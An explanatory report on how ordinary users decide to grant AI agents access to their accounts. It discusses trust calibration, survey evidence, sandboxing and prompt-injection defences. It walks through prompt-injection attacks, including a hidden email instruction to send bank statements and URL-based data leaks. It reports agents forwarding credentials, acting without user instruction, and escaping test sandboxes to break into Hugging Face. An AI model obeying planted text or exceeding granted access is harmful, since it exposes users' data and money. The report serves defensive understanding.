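# How non-expert users decide whether to trust AI agents with their accounts

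## What it means to give an AI agent access

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, carries out tasks by using tools such as email, a browser or a payment service. While a chatbot can draft a complaint about a late parcel for the user to send, an agent can find the order number in the user's inbox, fill in the shop's complaint form and watch for the reply. To do this, it needs access to the user's accounts. An access grant is the user's decision to let an agent read from or act in an account. Most people who make this decision have no training in security or software.

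Two consumer products illustrate the access that users give such agents. Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, launched an agent named Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse can send email, book travel, open a browser and fill in forms, according to Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Gangwar's *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* (2026), published just before the launch, reported that Muse would also track expenses in users' bank accounts. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed on 29 September with "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) explain that the user sets up a dot by giving it a goal, connecting the apps it needs and defining what it can do on its own. On 2 December the company extended dots from a $100-a-month plan to its $20 Plus plan.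 A dot's abilities depend on which accounts and services the user opens to it, as Forlini noted in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

An example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* shows the access users give in exchange for an agent's help. A dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. To do this, the dot needs a record of the purchase, which for most people is in an inbox. The same inbox probably also holds letters from a doctor, bank statements and password-reset messages for other accounts.

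*Trustworthy agents in practice*, an explainer from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent as a model working in a loop. The model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for help with receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, works out the amount and category, and submits the claim. When the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether it should open the company's expense policy on a shared drive. Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools it can use, and the environment in which it runs. Ordinary users have no say over how the developer trained the model and little over the harness. They influence the agent mostly by deciding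 which tools and environments it can access.

### Four ways in

The most orderly way to give an agent access is an app connector, a link that the account's provider supports. Typically the user signs in on the provider's own page and approves a list of permissions. The provider then issues the agent its own digital key, so the agent never receives the password and the user can cancel the key later without changing the password. The agent may still be able to change things in the account. In October 2026 OpenAI added a connector for Apple's iCloud that lets ChatGPT find emails, check a schedule and update calendar events. UT Austin's *Apps and Connectors*, a guide for the university's users, warns that some connectors can change information in the other system and urges care with any action that sends, edits, deletes, shares or moves information. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, part of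 the documentation for its agent, says that one connector may contain dozens of functions and that the user can decide whether each one needs approval.

Websites keep a visitor signed in by storing a small file in the browser, so an agent that operates the browser can use every account the user is logged in to there without being given the passwords. To a bank or shop, the agent's clicks can look much like the account holder's. OpenAI offers an extension that lets ChatGPT complete tasks in several common browsers. An agent can also run a browser on a remote computer and prompt the user to log in there, as the one in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) did. Either way, the agent can do more or less what the user can do on the site, unless the site or the agent's maker has added a check. For tasks that need no account, such as holiday research, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*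 (2025) recommends a "logged-out" mode.

Sharing a password is a cruder way to give access. The user may type it into the conversation or let the agent use saved logins. With permission, one of OpenAI's Dots agents can fill in logins from 1Password, a widely used password manager, or from ChatGPT's own equivalent, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. A password manager keeps the password out of the chat history, but the login still opens the whole account, often including the page for changing the delivery address. Access to payments can be narrower. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026, gives the checkout page a substitute for the card number and hides the real one from the agent. Before each purchase, the user reviews the merchant, items and total, and authorizes payment with a face or fingerprint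 scan.

Software installed on the user's own computer can access the most, since the user's files, programs and open browser sessions are on the same machine. In the blog post *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, the software engineer Sophie Alpert (2025) objected to this arrangement, arguing that modern desktop operating systems were "not really designed for strong security boundaries" between the things running on them. Muse and dots can avoid much of this exposure by working outside the user's computer. Each dot has its own cloud computer, and Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer that software isolates from others.

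Such a machine can serve as a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. A sandbox in a data centre keeps the agent away from the user's laptop, but not from an inbox that the user has connected to the agent. A single agent may also combine routes, reading mail through a connector and shopping with a saved password, while having no contact with the laptop.

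### The morning's email

Suppose a small-business owner connects her email to an agent and asks it every morning to deal with whatever came in overnight. OpenAI uses a very similar case to explain what can go wrong.

The agent lists the new messages and reads them. It files a newsletter, proposes a time for a meeting and answers a customer's question about opening hours. The next message looks like a supplier's query about an invoice. A paragraph below the greeting, perhaps in white type on a white background, contains an instruction to find the latest bank statements in the mailbox and send them to an address for "verification". The owner didn't write that instruction, but the model receives her request and the text of the email as parts of one long input, and it has to work out which parts are instructions to follow and which are only content to read. If it gets this wrong, it finds the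 statements and attaches them to a reply.

This is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text planted in something like an email or web page and follows it as if it were the user's instruction. OpenAI compares it to phishing that targets the model instead of a person. The attacker needed only the owner's email address and never broke into her mailbox. Each step relied on access she had granted the agent for a sensible reason. The agent reads messages to see which need an answer, searches to look up earlier correspondence, and sends in order to reply. If she had allowed it only to read, the planted paragraph could still have distorted its summary of the morning's mail, but the agent could not have emailed the statements to anyone.

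A sandbox would help if the planted paragraph led the agent to run a harmful program, and OpenAI uses sandboxing for that purpose when its models run code. It helps much less here because the statements leave through the mail service, which the agent must be able to reach to answer email.

The other obvious safeguard is a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or deny an action or a kind of access. OpenAI's agents often ask for final confirmation before they send an email or complete a purchase. When Mistral's agent shows a prompt, the user can continue, decline, or always allow that function for the rest of the session. Mistral advises users to check the recipient, subject and content before they click, and warns that pressing the stop button may be too late, since an action that has already reached the outside system should be considered done. An owner who reads the prompt and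 does not recognise the address can stop the theft. But if, ten messages earlier, she chose "always allow" for sending email, she will not see a prompt.

An access grant includes the settings that determine when the agent has to ask for approval. Anthropic lets users of its Claude apps set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so a person can let the agent read a calendar freely but still approve every invitation before it goes out. Many users will leave such settings unchanged, so the default determines when the agent has to ask. In September 2026, OpenAI made new connections to its Health feature follow the user's general setting, which is "Allow low-risk actions" by default. Under that setting, ChatGPT can use connected health data when relevant without asking each time, but it needs permission for something sensitive, such as emailing a training plan to a running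 partner.

Things can also go wrong without an attacker. The agent might accept a meeting that the owner meant to decline, or promise a customer a refund. An agent overreaches when it does more than the user asked, but this is hard to identify when the request was "deal with my email". OpenAI advises against instructions as broad as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. The advice is sound, but it is hard to follow with products that appeal to people because they take over whole areas of a routine. The owner could follow it partly by asking for drafts and sending them herself. Developers also add defences, including training models to recognise planted instructions, but Anthropic concedes that its safeguards, even combined, do not guarantee protection.

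### Trust, reliance and calibration

The owner's decision to connect her mailbox should depend on how well the agent handles mail, including hostile mail, but it depends partly on how well she thinks the agent handles it. *Trust in Automation* (2004), by John D. Lee and Katrina A. See, is the usual starting point for thinking about this gap between actual and perceived ability. It reviews research on how people work with automatic systems such as autopilots and industrial controls.

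Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a helper, human or machine, will serve a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is an act, such as leaving the autopilot on or connecting a mailbox. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and the effort of setting a system up. Someone who distrusts Meta may still connect an inbox to Muse because they have two hundred unread messages. Someone else may think highly of dots but never get round to creating one. Asking people how they feel about agents is therefore a poor way to find out what they have connected.

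Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how much the system deserves it for that use. Lee and See compared trust with the system's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and it leads people to misuse the system. In one of their examples, the automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed in 1995. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for many hours before it ran aground. Lee and See called trust that falls short of a system's capabilities distrust, though later writers often call it undertrust. Some paper-mill operators, for instance, rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

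Lee and See added two refinements that suit account access well. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A user with poor resolution trusts a careful agent and a careless one about equally. Specificity is the extent to which trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time, rather than to the whole product. An agent may summarise email very well and still follow instructions planted in a message, so a month of good summaries is weak grounds for letting it send email. The product may also change while someone is using it. Dots ran on a model named GPT-6 Astra at launch, but about two months later, Forlini reported, OpenAI was routing their tasks among several models, so an opinion formed in October was partly about a different system.

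### Four possible outcomes

Any request for access ends in one of four ways, depending on whether the access is safe and whether the user agrees to it.

| | The access is safe | The access is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **The user grants it** | Safe access granted: the user gets useful help at an acceptable risk | Unsafe access granted: the user is exposed to theft or overreach, often through overtrust |
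| **The user refuses it** | Safe access refused: the user does the work by hand, often through undertrust | Unsafe access refused: the user avoids the exposure |

Because all account access carries some risk, "safe" has to mean that the likely harm is small compared with the benefit for a particular user, account and set of permissions. Whether access is safe doesn't depend on how things happen to turn out. If an agent follows instructions planted in emails, giving it access to a mailbox is unsafe even on days when no attacker writes.

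Refusing to give an agent access can avoid a real risk or give up safe help, and the two look identical from outside. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (October 2026), the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he would love to have an agent order things and pay his bills, but he does not trust Muse or dots with his email, banking details or health records. If the products are as vulnerable as he believes, he is avoiding unsafe access. Someone who heard his warning and refused to let an agent read even a shared calendar of school holidays would probably be giving up safe help for no benefit.

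Advice that only makes people refuse more does not improve calibration, which is how closely their decisions follow the safety of the access. Suppose users receive 100 requests for access, 60 safe and 40 unsafe, and grant half of each kind because they cannot tell them apart. They grant 30 safe requests and 20 unsafe ones. If a frightening news story then leads them to grant only one in five of each kind, they grant 12 safe requests and 8 unsafe ones. Unsafe grants fall from 20 to 8, but refusals of safe requests rise from 30 to 48, and two fifths of the requests they grant are still unsafe. Users who could partly tell the difference might grant 48 safe requests and the same 8 unsafe ones, getting four times as much useful help as the frightened users with no more unsafe access.

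A blanket warning can still be worth giving. In the example, it prevents 12 unsafe grants but also leads to 18 refusals of safe access, so it reduces total losses if an unsafe grant does, on average, more than one and a half times as much harm as a refusal of safe access. That condition is easy to meet for a bank account but may well not be met for a shopping list.

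## What people say they would allow and what they allow

To judge how closely the access people grant to agents matches what is safe, researchers first need to know what people grant. The companies that make agents can count connected accounts, but outsiders mostly rely on less direct evidence, such as survey answers, choices in hypothetical scenarios, forum posts, or logins that a bank happened to notice.

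SEON, which sells fraud prevention, published a survey of 2,026 US adults in November 2026. Bacudo (2026) reported in *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* that 68% said they use an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task, but 50% said they were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details to complete a purchase they had requested. This discomfort was most common among baby boomers (65%) and least common among millennials (34%). When asked what they would share with an agent, 38% chose their location, 34% their purchase history, 34% their calendar and only 15% financial information, while 32% said they would share nothing.

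SEON ran the survey online and weighted the answers to match the US population on nine demographic variables, which is reasonable practice. However, the company has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells tools for telling helpful agents from harmful ones, and its chief executive promoted them when presenting the findings. The 68% is also harder to interpret than the 50%, because respondents may have counted any chatbot as an agent. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week could have answered yes without connecting an account.

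Other surveys suggest that people are less willing to let an agent act for them than to let it gather information. In PYMNTS's *79% of Consumers Want AI Credit Agents to Explain Themselves* (2026), 63% of US consumers would let an agent compare credit offers, but only 49% would let it apply for one. PYMNTS's *Giving AI Credit*, an October report carrying the logo of the payments company Thredd, describes the same reluctance to let an agent submit an application, even with the consumer's approval. A survey by the consultancy Accenture found more enthusiasm. According to Hale (2026), in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*, one in ten consumers surveyed already trusted agents to complete transactions without approval, and 74% trusted a personal agent more than their best friend. The 74% figure must depend heavily on what people took "trust" to mean.

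PYMNTS is a trade publisher and Accenture advises companies on technology, so neither is an impartial check on SEON. University researchers have come closer to an impartial check by giving people specific requests to answer.

### Choices in a simulated assistant

For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a website where people trained an imaginary personal assistant. They recruited 205 US adults through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and removed two for invalid responses. Each participant answered 20 questions about permissions, drawn from a pool covering eight domains, from entertainment to finance. For example, a question might be whether to share their Social Security number with a tax-management tool so that the assistant could retrieve last year's tax filing. For each piece of data, the participant chose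 between "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never share".

In five of the 20 questions, the researchers included data that the task did not need. They warned participants on every permission question that the agent or its tools might collect too much, and they opened the study with questions about privacy, which tends to make people more careful. But participants had nothing real at stake, since those who agreed to share a bank account number never had to provide it.

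The study's best-known figure is for finance, where willingness to share data was lowest. Participants answered "always share" to an average of 22.2% of the requests for data in finance tasks, compared with 55.6% in entertainment. They answered "never share" to 16.9% and 2.9% respectively. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* mistakenly treated the entertainment figure, rounded to 56%, as a share of participants rather than of requests.

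Nor does 22% mean that participants refused the other 78%. The table gives their answers for five of the study's 21 tools.

| Tool | Always share | Yes, but ask next time | No, but ask next time | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Music | 68.3% | 30.2% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Email, for work | 27.7% | 53.6% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Cloud drive, for work | 22.6% | 64.5% | 7.3% | 5.6% |
| Banking | 24.8% | 50.6% | 11.3% | 13.2% |
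| Tax management | 22.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% | 18.0% |

Three quarters of the banking requests got a yes. What participants mostly held back was permission for next time.

Answers also varied with the kind of data. Participants withheld Social Security numbers in about 46% of the cases where the task needed them, and a child's name 65% of the time. They almost always shared the details of meetings. Their answers about account credentials, such as usernames and passwords, had a standard deviation of 0.498. If each answer is counted as either allowing or refusing, participants were almost evenly split, since an exactly even split would give 0.5.

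Participants were cautious about sensitive data but still shared data the assistant did not need. They shared it about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and still allowed it in 38% of cases when they had correctly judged it unnecessary. The unneeded requests did make some people more cautious. Of all participants, 79% chose "never share" at least once on the five questions with unneeded requests, compared with 68% on the questions without them, although the five questions gave them fewer chances to do so.

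In the same study, participants who had named travel as a privacy concern answered "always share" to 20.3% of travel requests, compared with 36.0% for the whole sample. For finance, the figures were 22.4% among those who had named it as a concern and 22.2% for the whole sample, so a stated worry about finance did not help predict how often a participant would grant standing permission there. Worrying about financial privacy may have made no difference to people's choices, or those who did not list it as a concern may have been just as careful with their bank details as those who did.

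People's past choices predicted their decisions better than their stated attitudes did. Wu and colleagues built a model that used some of a participant's answers, and those of similar participants, to predict the rest. It was right 85.1% of the time overall and 81.5% of the time in finance. With only the person's background and stated attitudes, its accuracy fell to 66.9%. Adding one to four of that person's answers raised it to 77.7%.

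People chose "allow" in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data, so a program that always guessed "allow" would have been right 69% of the time. That is slightly better than the model did using only background and attitudes. So age, education and stated concern for privacy seem to have added very little to its accuracy, while a handful of actual choices added a lot.

The researchers tested only settled answers, "always" and "never", and left out the "ask me next time" responses, which made up more than half of the total. All the answers came from a single session of about 18 minutes. The result is good evidence that people with firm views apply them consistently in one sitting, but the study did not test whether those views predict what the same people would connect to a real agent some months later.

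### Email

Bacudo gives SEON's figure for calendars but not for email, so the email row in the table is the closest measure of stated willingness. Participants approved 81% of requests involving work email, and about two thirds of those approvals came with "ask me next time".

Each request in the study concerned particular pieces of data for a task the participant could see, so the result does not mean that 81% of people would connect a mailbox. The small-business owner who connects her email to an agent gives it access to everything in the mailbox, including for tasks she has not thought of yet, so a person could sensibly agree to every request in the study and still refuse to connect a mailbox.

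Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what people do with a real agent in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, using Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. They collected 1.1 million posts and comments from the end of January to late April 2026, used language models to pick out and label first-person accounts, and analysed 73,093 of them. The users in these posts had already chosen to run an agent, and some of them described the limits they had set. One let the agent handle outgoing messages but kept a single rule, "nothing sends without a human".

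That arrangement resembles the most common answer in Wu and colleagues' study, where people said yes but kept the next decision for themselves. But it is only one person's arrangement, and Ma and colleagues did not count how many users had connected a mailbox or how many of those let the agent send email without asking.

### Company data and the moment of installation

Giving an agent access to business data can expose customers, colleagues or an employer, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with personal email. One OpenClaw user who was thinking of running the agent at work said they were "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Another planned to use only models running on their own equipment for "internal stuff", which would keep it from an outside provider.

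Wu and colleagues' participants approved 87% of requests involving a cloud drive for work, but they withheld what the study calls "work information" 57% of the time. They were careless with details that sounded harmless, sharing the name of a company's workspace on the messaging service Slack in 89% of instances when the task did not require it. However, they were answering about an imaginary job, with no real company policy or client to consider. Neither study counted employees or small-business owners who had connected real company data, so the evidence here is too thin to estimate how common that is.

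The OpenClaw posts are more informative about when people decide. Ma and colleagues found that users who wrote about risk usually described access they had granted rather than damage they had suffered. These users had decided at installation, before any particular task, which files, credentials and networks the agent could reach. One user put OpenClaw on a rented server "to avoid it having access to my files". Another warned that the default configuration left the agent's control panel open to anyone who found the machine's address, and listed four changes the owner had to make to close it. People who accepted the defaults also made a decision about access, possibly without noticing.

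Installation is an awkward time to decide what an agent can access, because the user has seen little or none of its work and may not know which tasks will turn out to be useful. It is tempting to grant access either to everything or to very little, and that choice then applies to every later task. The user also has little basis yet for what Lee and See call specificity, which is trust in one function rather than in the whole product.

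Some users did return to the settings, and posts about what the agent could do on its own usually described giving it more access. One user was arranging for the agent to have a phone number and "access to a debit card".

Ma and colleagues' point about installation describes a recurring pattern, but they did not measure how often it occurs. They based it largely on a close reading of random samples of 20 excerpts for each of the two most common outcomes among posts about the agent's reach. About a tenth of all posts concerned reach. Users wrote more often about whether OpenClaw worked and what it cost. The researchers could not tell whether many posts came from one person. They also caution that people who posted about OpenClaw in its first months were early adopters. Many had set up servers or edited configuration files, so they probably had more technical skill than the typical user of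 Muse or dots.

### Bank accounts

People say they are most reluctant to give agents access where money is involved, yet banks have reportedly found agents in their customers' accounts. In *Scoop*, an Axios story of 22 October, Mills (2026) reported that major US banks were detecting third-party agents they had not vetted. The customer had generally given the agent permission and a login. Mills calls this access "unauthorized" even when the customer had agreed to it, because most banks require customers to log in themselves. In other cases, her sources said, agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of the user's instructions.

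On 13 October Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank, said it was already blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them, as Hong (2026) reported in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*. A spokesperson for Chase, the company's consumer bank, told Mills that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone.

The reports of detections all trace back to one Axios story. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, published a day later, relied on that story and on an interview with Mills, who said that "in a lot of cases" customers had handed over a username or password. Mills did not name her sources or say how many accounts were involved. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the detections.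 Morgan Stanley told Mills that it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", though this may not cover agents that customers let in.

If the sources are right, some people do give agents their bank passwords. The split over account credentials in Wu and colleagues' study makes that easy to believe. The reports don't estimate how many people do this, and the banks may not know, because a bank can count only the agents it recognises. Mills reported that many banks cannot tell whether a customer is directing an agent's actions. Detecting an agent therefore shows that it was in the account, but not what the customer wanted from it, whether they understood that a login could let it transfer money as well as read the account, or who would bear the loss if something went wrong.

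Customers may also hand over a password because they have no better way to connect. Most banks let outside software read account information without acting on it, or are moving that way, and budgeting programs such as Quicken have long had this kind of access. Read-only access lets an agent track spending without being able to move money. Where the bank or the agent does not support it, customers may have to choose between sharing their password and not using the agent. Sharing the password then partly reflects a lack of alternatives, and does not show a considered preference for giving an agent full control.

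### Comparing different groups of people

SEON's 15% and the bank detections can be consistent with people doing what they say. Fifteen percent of US adults is roughly 40 million people. If one in a hundred of them had given an agent a bank login, banks could find agents in some 400,000 customers' accounts, even if everybody in the other 85% had done exactly what they told the survey.

Differences between the samples would also produce an apparent gap on their own. SEON surveyed adults in general, including those who want nothing to do with agents. The OpenClaw posts come from people who had installed one or tried to, and the bank detections mostly concern people who had already shared a login. Each source excludes more reluctant people than the one before, so the people who remain will look more willing than the public even if nobody has changed their mind.

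The questions also differed. "Would you share financial information with an AI agent?" is abstract, and people lose nothing by answering cautiously. A customer who hands over a login may be responding to an offer to find and cancel forgotten subscriptions. Wu and colleagues' participants were deciding about single items of data in 2025, before Muse or dots had launched. A person could refuse in the survey, say yes to most of the scenarios and connect a bank account a year later, and reasonably treat these as three separate decisions.

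To find a real contradiction, researchers would need to ask people what they would allow and then record what the same people connect, ideally for the same account and the same kinds of action. Even then, a mismatch might not be a contradiction. Half of SEON's respondents said they were uncomfortable with an agent using their card, which is not the same as saying they would refuse. Someone with doubts may still connect an agent because the brand is familiar or the chore is tedious.

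## What sandboxing and prompt-injection claims promise

Companies that offer agents to the public try to settle such doubts with security claims, often about sandboxing or prompt injection. Sandboxing limits what an agent can reach, whatever instructions it follows. Defences against prompt injection are meant to reduce how often an attacker can get it to follow malicious instructions. *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, 2026) similarly divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic writes that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access.

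### What a sandbox limits

A sandbox blocks actions that an agent isn't permitted to take. If the agent tries to open a file outside its permitted folders, the operating system or virtual machine software blocks it. Limits on programs can stop the agent from installing software or running code from the internet. Network limits restrict which addresses it can contact, often by sending all its traffic through a gateway that checks each destination. These limits don't rely on the model's judgement, so they can hold even if an attacker has completely misled the model.

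OpenAI set such limits on the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser it launched in October 2025. According to the company's list, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, the agent cannot run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. It also cannot open the user's files, other programs on the computer, saved passwords or autofill data. These rules do a good deal to protect the computer but little to protect an account the user is already logged in to, because the agent can click "send" on an open page without needing a file, another program or a saved password.

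An agent with its own computer has the same gap. The small-business owner's sandbox has to let the agent reach her mail provider. A gateway that checks only destinations would allow both a reply to a customer and a message carrying bank statements to a thief, because both connect to that provider. Blocking only the second would require checking the recipient and the attachment, which would be a limit on the mail account rather than on the machine.

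*ChatGPT Agent Security Risks*, by the security vendor Adversa AI, describes a similar gap. ChatGPT agent's browser runs in a cloud sandbox, but planted instructions can still make it visit an attacker's website and submit a form there. Adversa found no documented mechanism that stops data from leaving this way. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) argues that agents like OpenClaw are insecure because they combine untrusted text, autonomous action, extensions and privileged access in one loop. A sandbox can narrow the agent's access to the machine, but it leaves the rest of that combination in place.

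*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much a sandbox helps. The researchers built 120 scenarios in fictional workplaces, took an agent through a long session of ordinary work in each, and placed an attack in one item it would read. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, they compared standard OpenClaw with NemoClaw, Nvidia's version, which isolates files and controls outgoing network traffic. Attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases with OpenClaw and 45.8% with NemoClaw. For attacks by email, the figures were 45.0% and 58.3%. These results show no sign that the sandbox helped, though with so few cases, chance could explain the higher rates with NemoClaw.

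This is less surprising given how the researchers counted success. An attack succeeded if, for example, the attacker's false details ended up in an email draft, or the agent overwrote a trusted configuration file. Writing drafts and editing files were part of the agent's job. The researchers also intercepted everything the agent tried to send out, so they learned little about whether NemoClaw's network limits would have blocked data sent to a forbidden address.

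Isolation can also fail outright. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from test sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Wright, 2026, *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid*).

### Instructions and data in one stream

The gap around the mailbox matters mostly because the model can follow planted instructions. It receives the developer's rules, the owner's request and the planted email as one long input. Markers can label where each part came from, but they don't restrict the model the way a file limit restricts a program. The model has learned from examples how much weight to give text under each label, and it can misjudge a new case.

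Older software had a similar problem with databases, where text a visitor typed into a form could be run as a command. Programmers largely solved it by passing commands and data to the database separately. Today's language models have no equivalent separation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new 'instruction hierarchy' could make AI models harder to fool* describes an early attempt to train one in. OpenAI's researchers argued that models often gave text from untrusted third parties the same priority as the developer's instructions, and they proposed teaching models an explicit ranking.

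A ranking helps with a crude attack, such as an email that orders the agent to ignore its owner. It helps less with the owner's normal mail, which is full of requests she wants the agent to act on, such as a customer asking to move an appointment or a supplier asking for a copy of an invoice. An agent that ignored every request in an email would be useless to her, so it has to judge which ones she would approve.

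OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. Its example, which outside researchers reported in 2025, was an email that looked like routine follow-up on a staffing matter and told the assistant it had permission to send an employee's details to an outside address. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for thorough research into the day's emails. OpenAI compares spotting such a message to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

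Wei and colleagues found a related weakness in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model checked other sources when a planted web page contained an order, but when a page with the same styling stated a false fact, it accepted the fact and used it in its work. The comparison covered only three cases, but it fits OpenAI's account, since a model trained to resist commands has no command to refuse when a page only states a false fact.

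Few people in the field expect a complete fix for prompt injection soon. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI has said some attacks on AI browsers will probably never go away. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never be completely preventable and advises organisations to limit its impact, according to Techzine.

### Training, monitors, action checks and confirmations

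Developers use several defences at once, and a claim that an agent has "protection against prompt injection" may refer to any of them.

Training teaches the model to recognise planted instructions and carry on with the user's task. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the company also trains automated attackers to search for weaknesses so that it can fix them before criminals find them. The company reports that most of the attempts it knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT conversations fail because the trained model refuses. This is encouraging, though that count would miss any theft nobody noticed. A critical commentary, mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), dismisses such training as mostly wasted effort with no impact on attackers. That goes too far if OpenAI is right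 that attackers had to abandon simple commands for more elaborate deception, although the training didn't stop them.

Monitors are separate systems that watch for attacks and try to block them. OpenAI says its monitors scan continuously and that it updates them quickly as new attacks appear. A company that runs an agent for millions of people can notice an attack on some of them and protect the others, although this comes too late for the first victims. OpenAI concedes that filters that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless usually miss fully developed social engineering attacks.

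An action check evaluates what the agent is about to do, regardless of the text that led to it. OpenAI reasons that an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an agent ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a stranger. If the influence is hard to detect, the developer can still guard the dangerous ability.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains one such check. A web address can contain data, and a site can record every address that a visitor requests. An attacker can therefore try to make an agent load a web address with, say, the user's email address added to the end. Loading it gives the attacker the data, even if the page looks blank. Limiting agents to a list of trusted sites would not solve the problem, because many reputable sites redirect visitors to other sites.

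OpenAI instead compares the exact address with an index of public web addresses, which it compiles without access to any user's conversations. If the address is in the index, it is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, and the agent can load it automatically. If not, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI guarantees only that the check prevents the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself, not that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. The check would not help the owner either, because her bank statements leave as an email attachment.

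Confirmations leave the last decision to the user, who may not read them carefully. A confirmation can also fail to appear, because the developer's system must first recognise that the action is sensitive. Atlas had a "Watch Mode" that was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites whenever the user looked away. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) describes trying the browser on an online banking site and on GitHub, where programmers store code. The agent carried on after he switched to another application. He ran this brief test in the week of the launch, and OpenAI may have fixed the fault since.

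### What an attack success rate measures

Companies and researchers usually rate these defences by attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's aim. Some companies instead publish the share that fail. Both figures depend on which attacks the testers tried, what they counted as success and what the agent was doing at the time.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to figures OpenAI published on 7 October 2026. A direct attack arrives in the conversation itself, while an indirect one is in outside content that the agent reads. An agent that handles email is exposed mainly to indirect attacks, which succeeded about once in 35 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 for direct attacks. Someone who saw only the higher figure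 would greatly underestimate the risk to a mailbox. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports the same pattern in the earlier GPT-5.6's system card, a developer's published account of its safety tests. Dots launched on a different model, GPT-6 Astra, so neither set of figures measures how often attacks on dots succeed.

Wei and colleagues measured far higher rates in their independent test. The last column includes attacks in "skill" files, which an agent treats as its operating procedures.

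| Model, running in OpenClaw | Attacks by email | Attacks by web page | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.0% | 45.0% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |

These rates are compatible with OpenAI's 2.87% because the models are older, OpenClaw lacks some of the layers of defense that a company can build around its own product, and the attacks were better. The researchers refined the attacks against leading models until they read like credible workplace messages, made the emails appear to come from trusted senders, and let the agent do more than 40 turns of legitimate work before it encountered one. The results are better evidence of what a careful attacker could do to an agent of early 2026 than of what the average malicious email could do.

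An overall rate also leaves out differences that matter to a user. In the test, Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded login credentials or carried out a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did so in 60% to 63% of cases. But attempts to steal data succeeded 65% of the time with Sonnet 4.6, so the 40% average would understate the risk for a user who mostly feared a leak of confidential mail.

A low success rate can still add up to a high chance of loss, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 in a row fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. In general, with a success rate *p* and *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a success rate of 2.87%, that chance passes 50% on the 24th attempt and reaches about 95% by the 100th.

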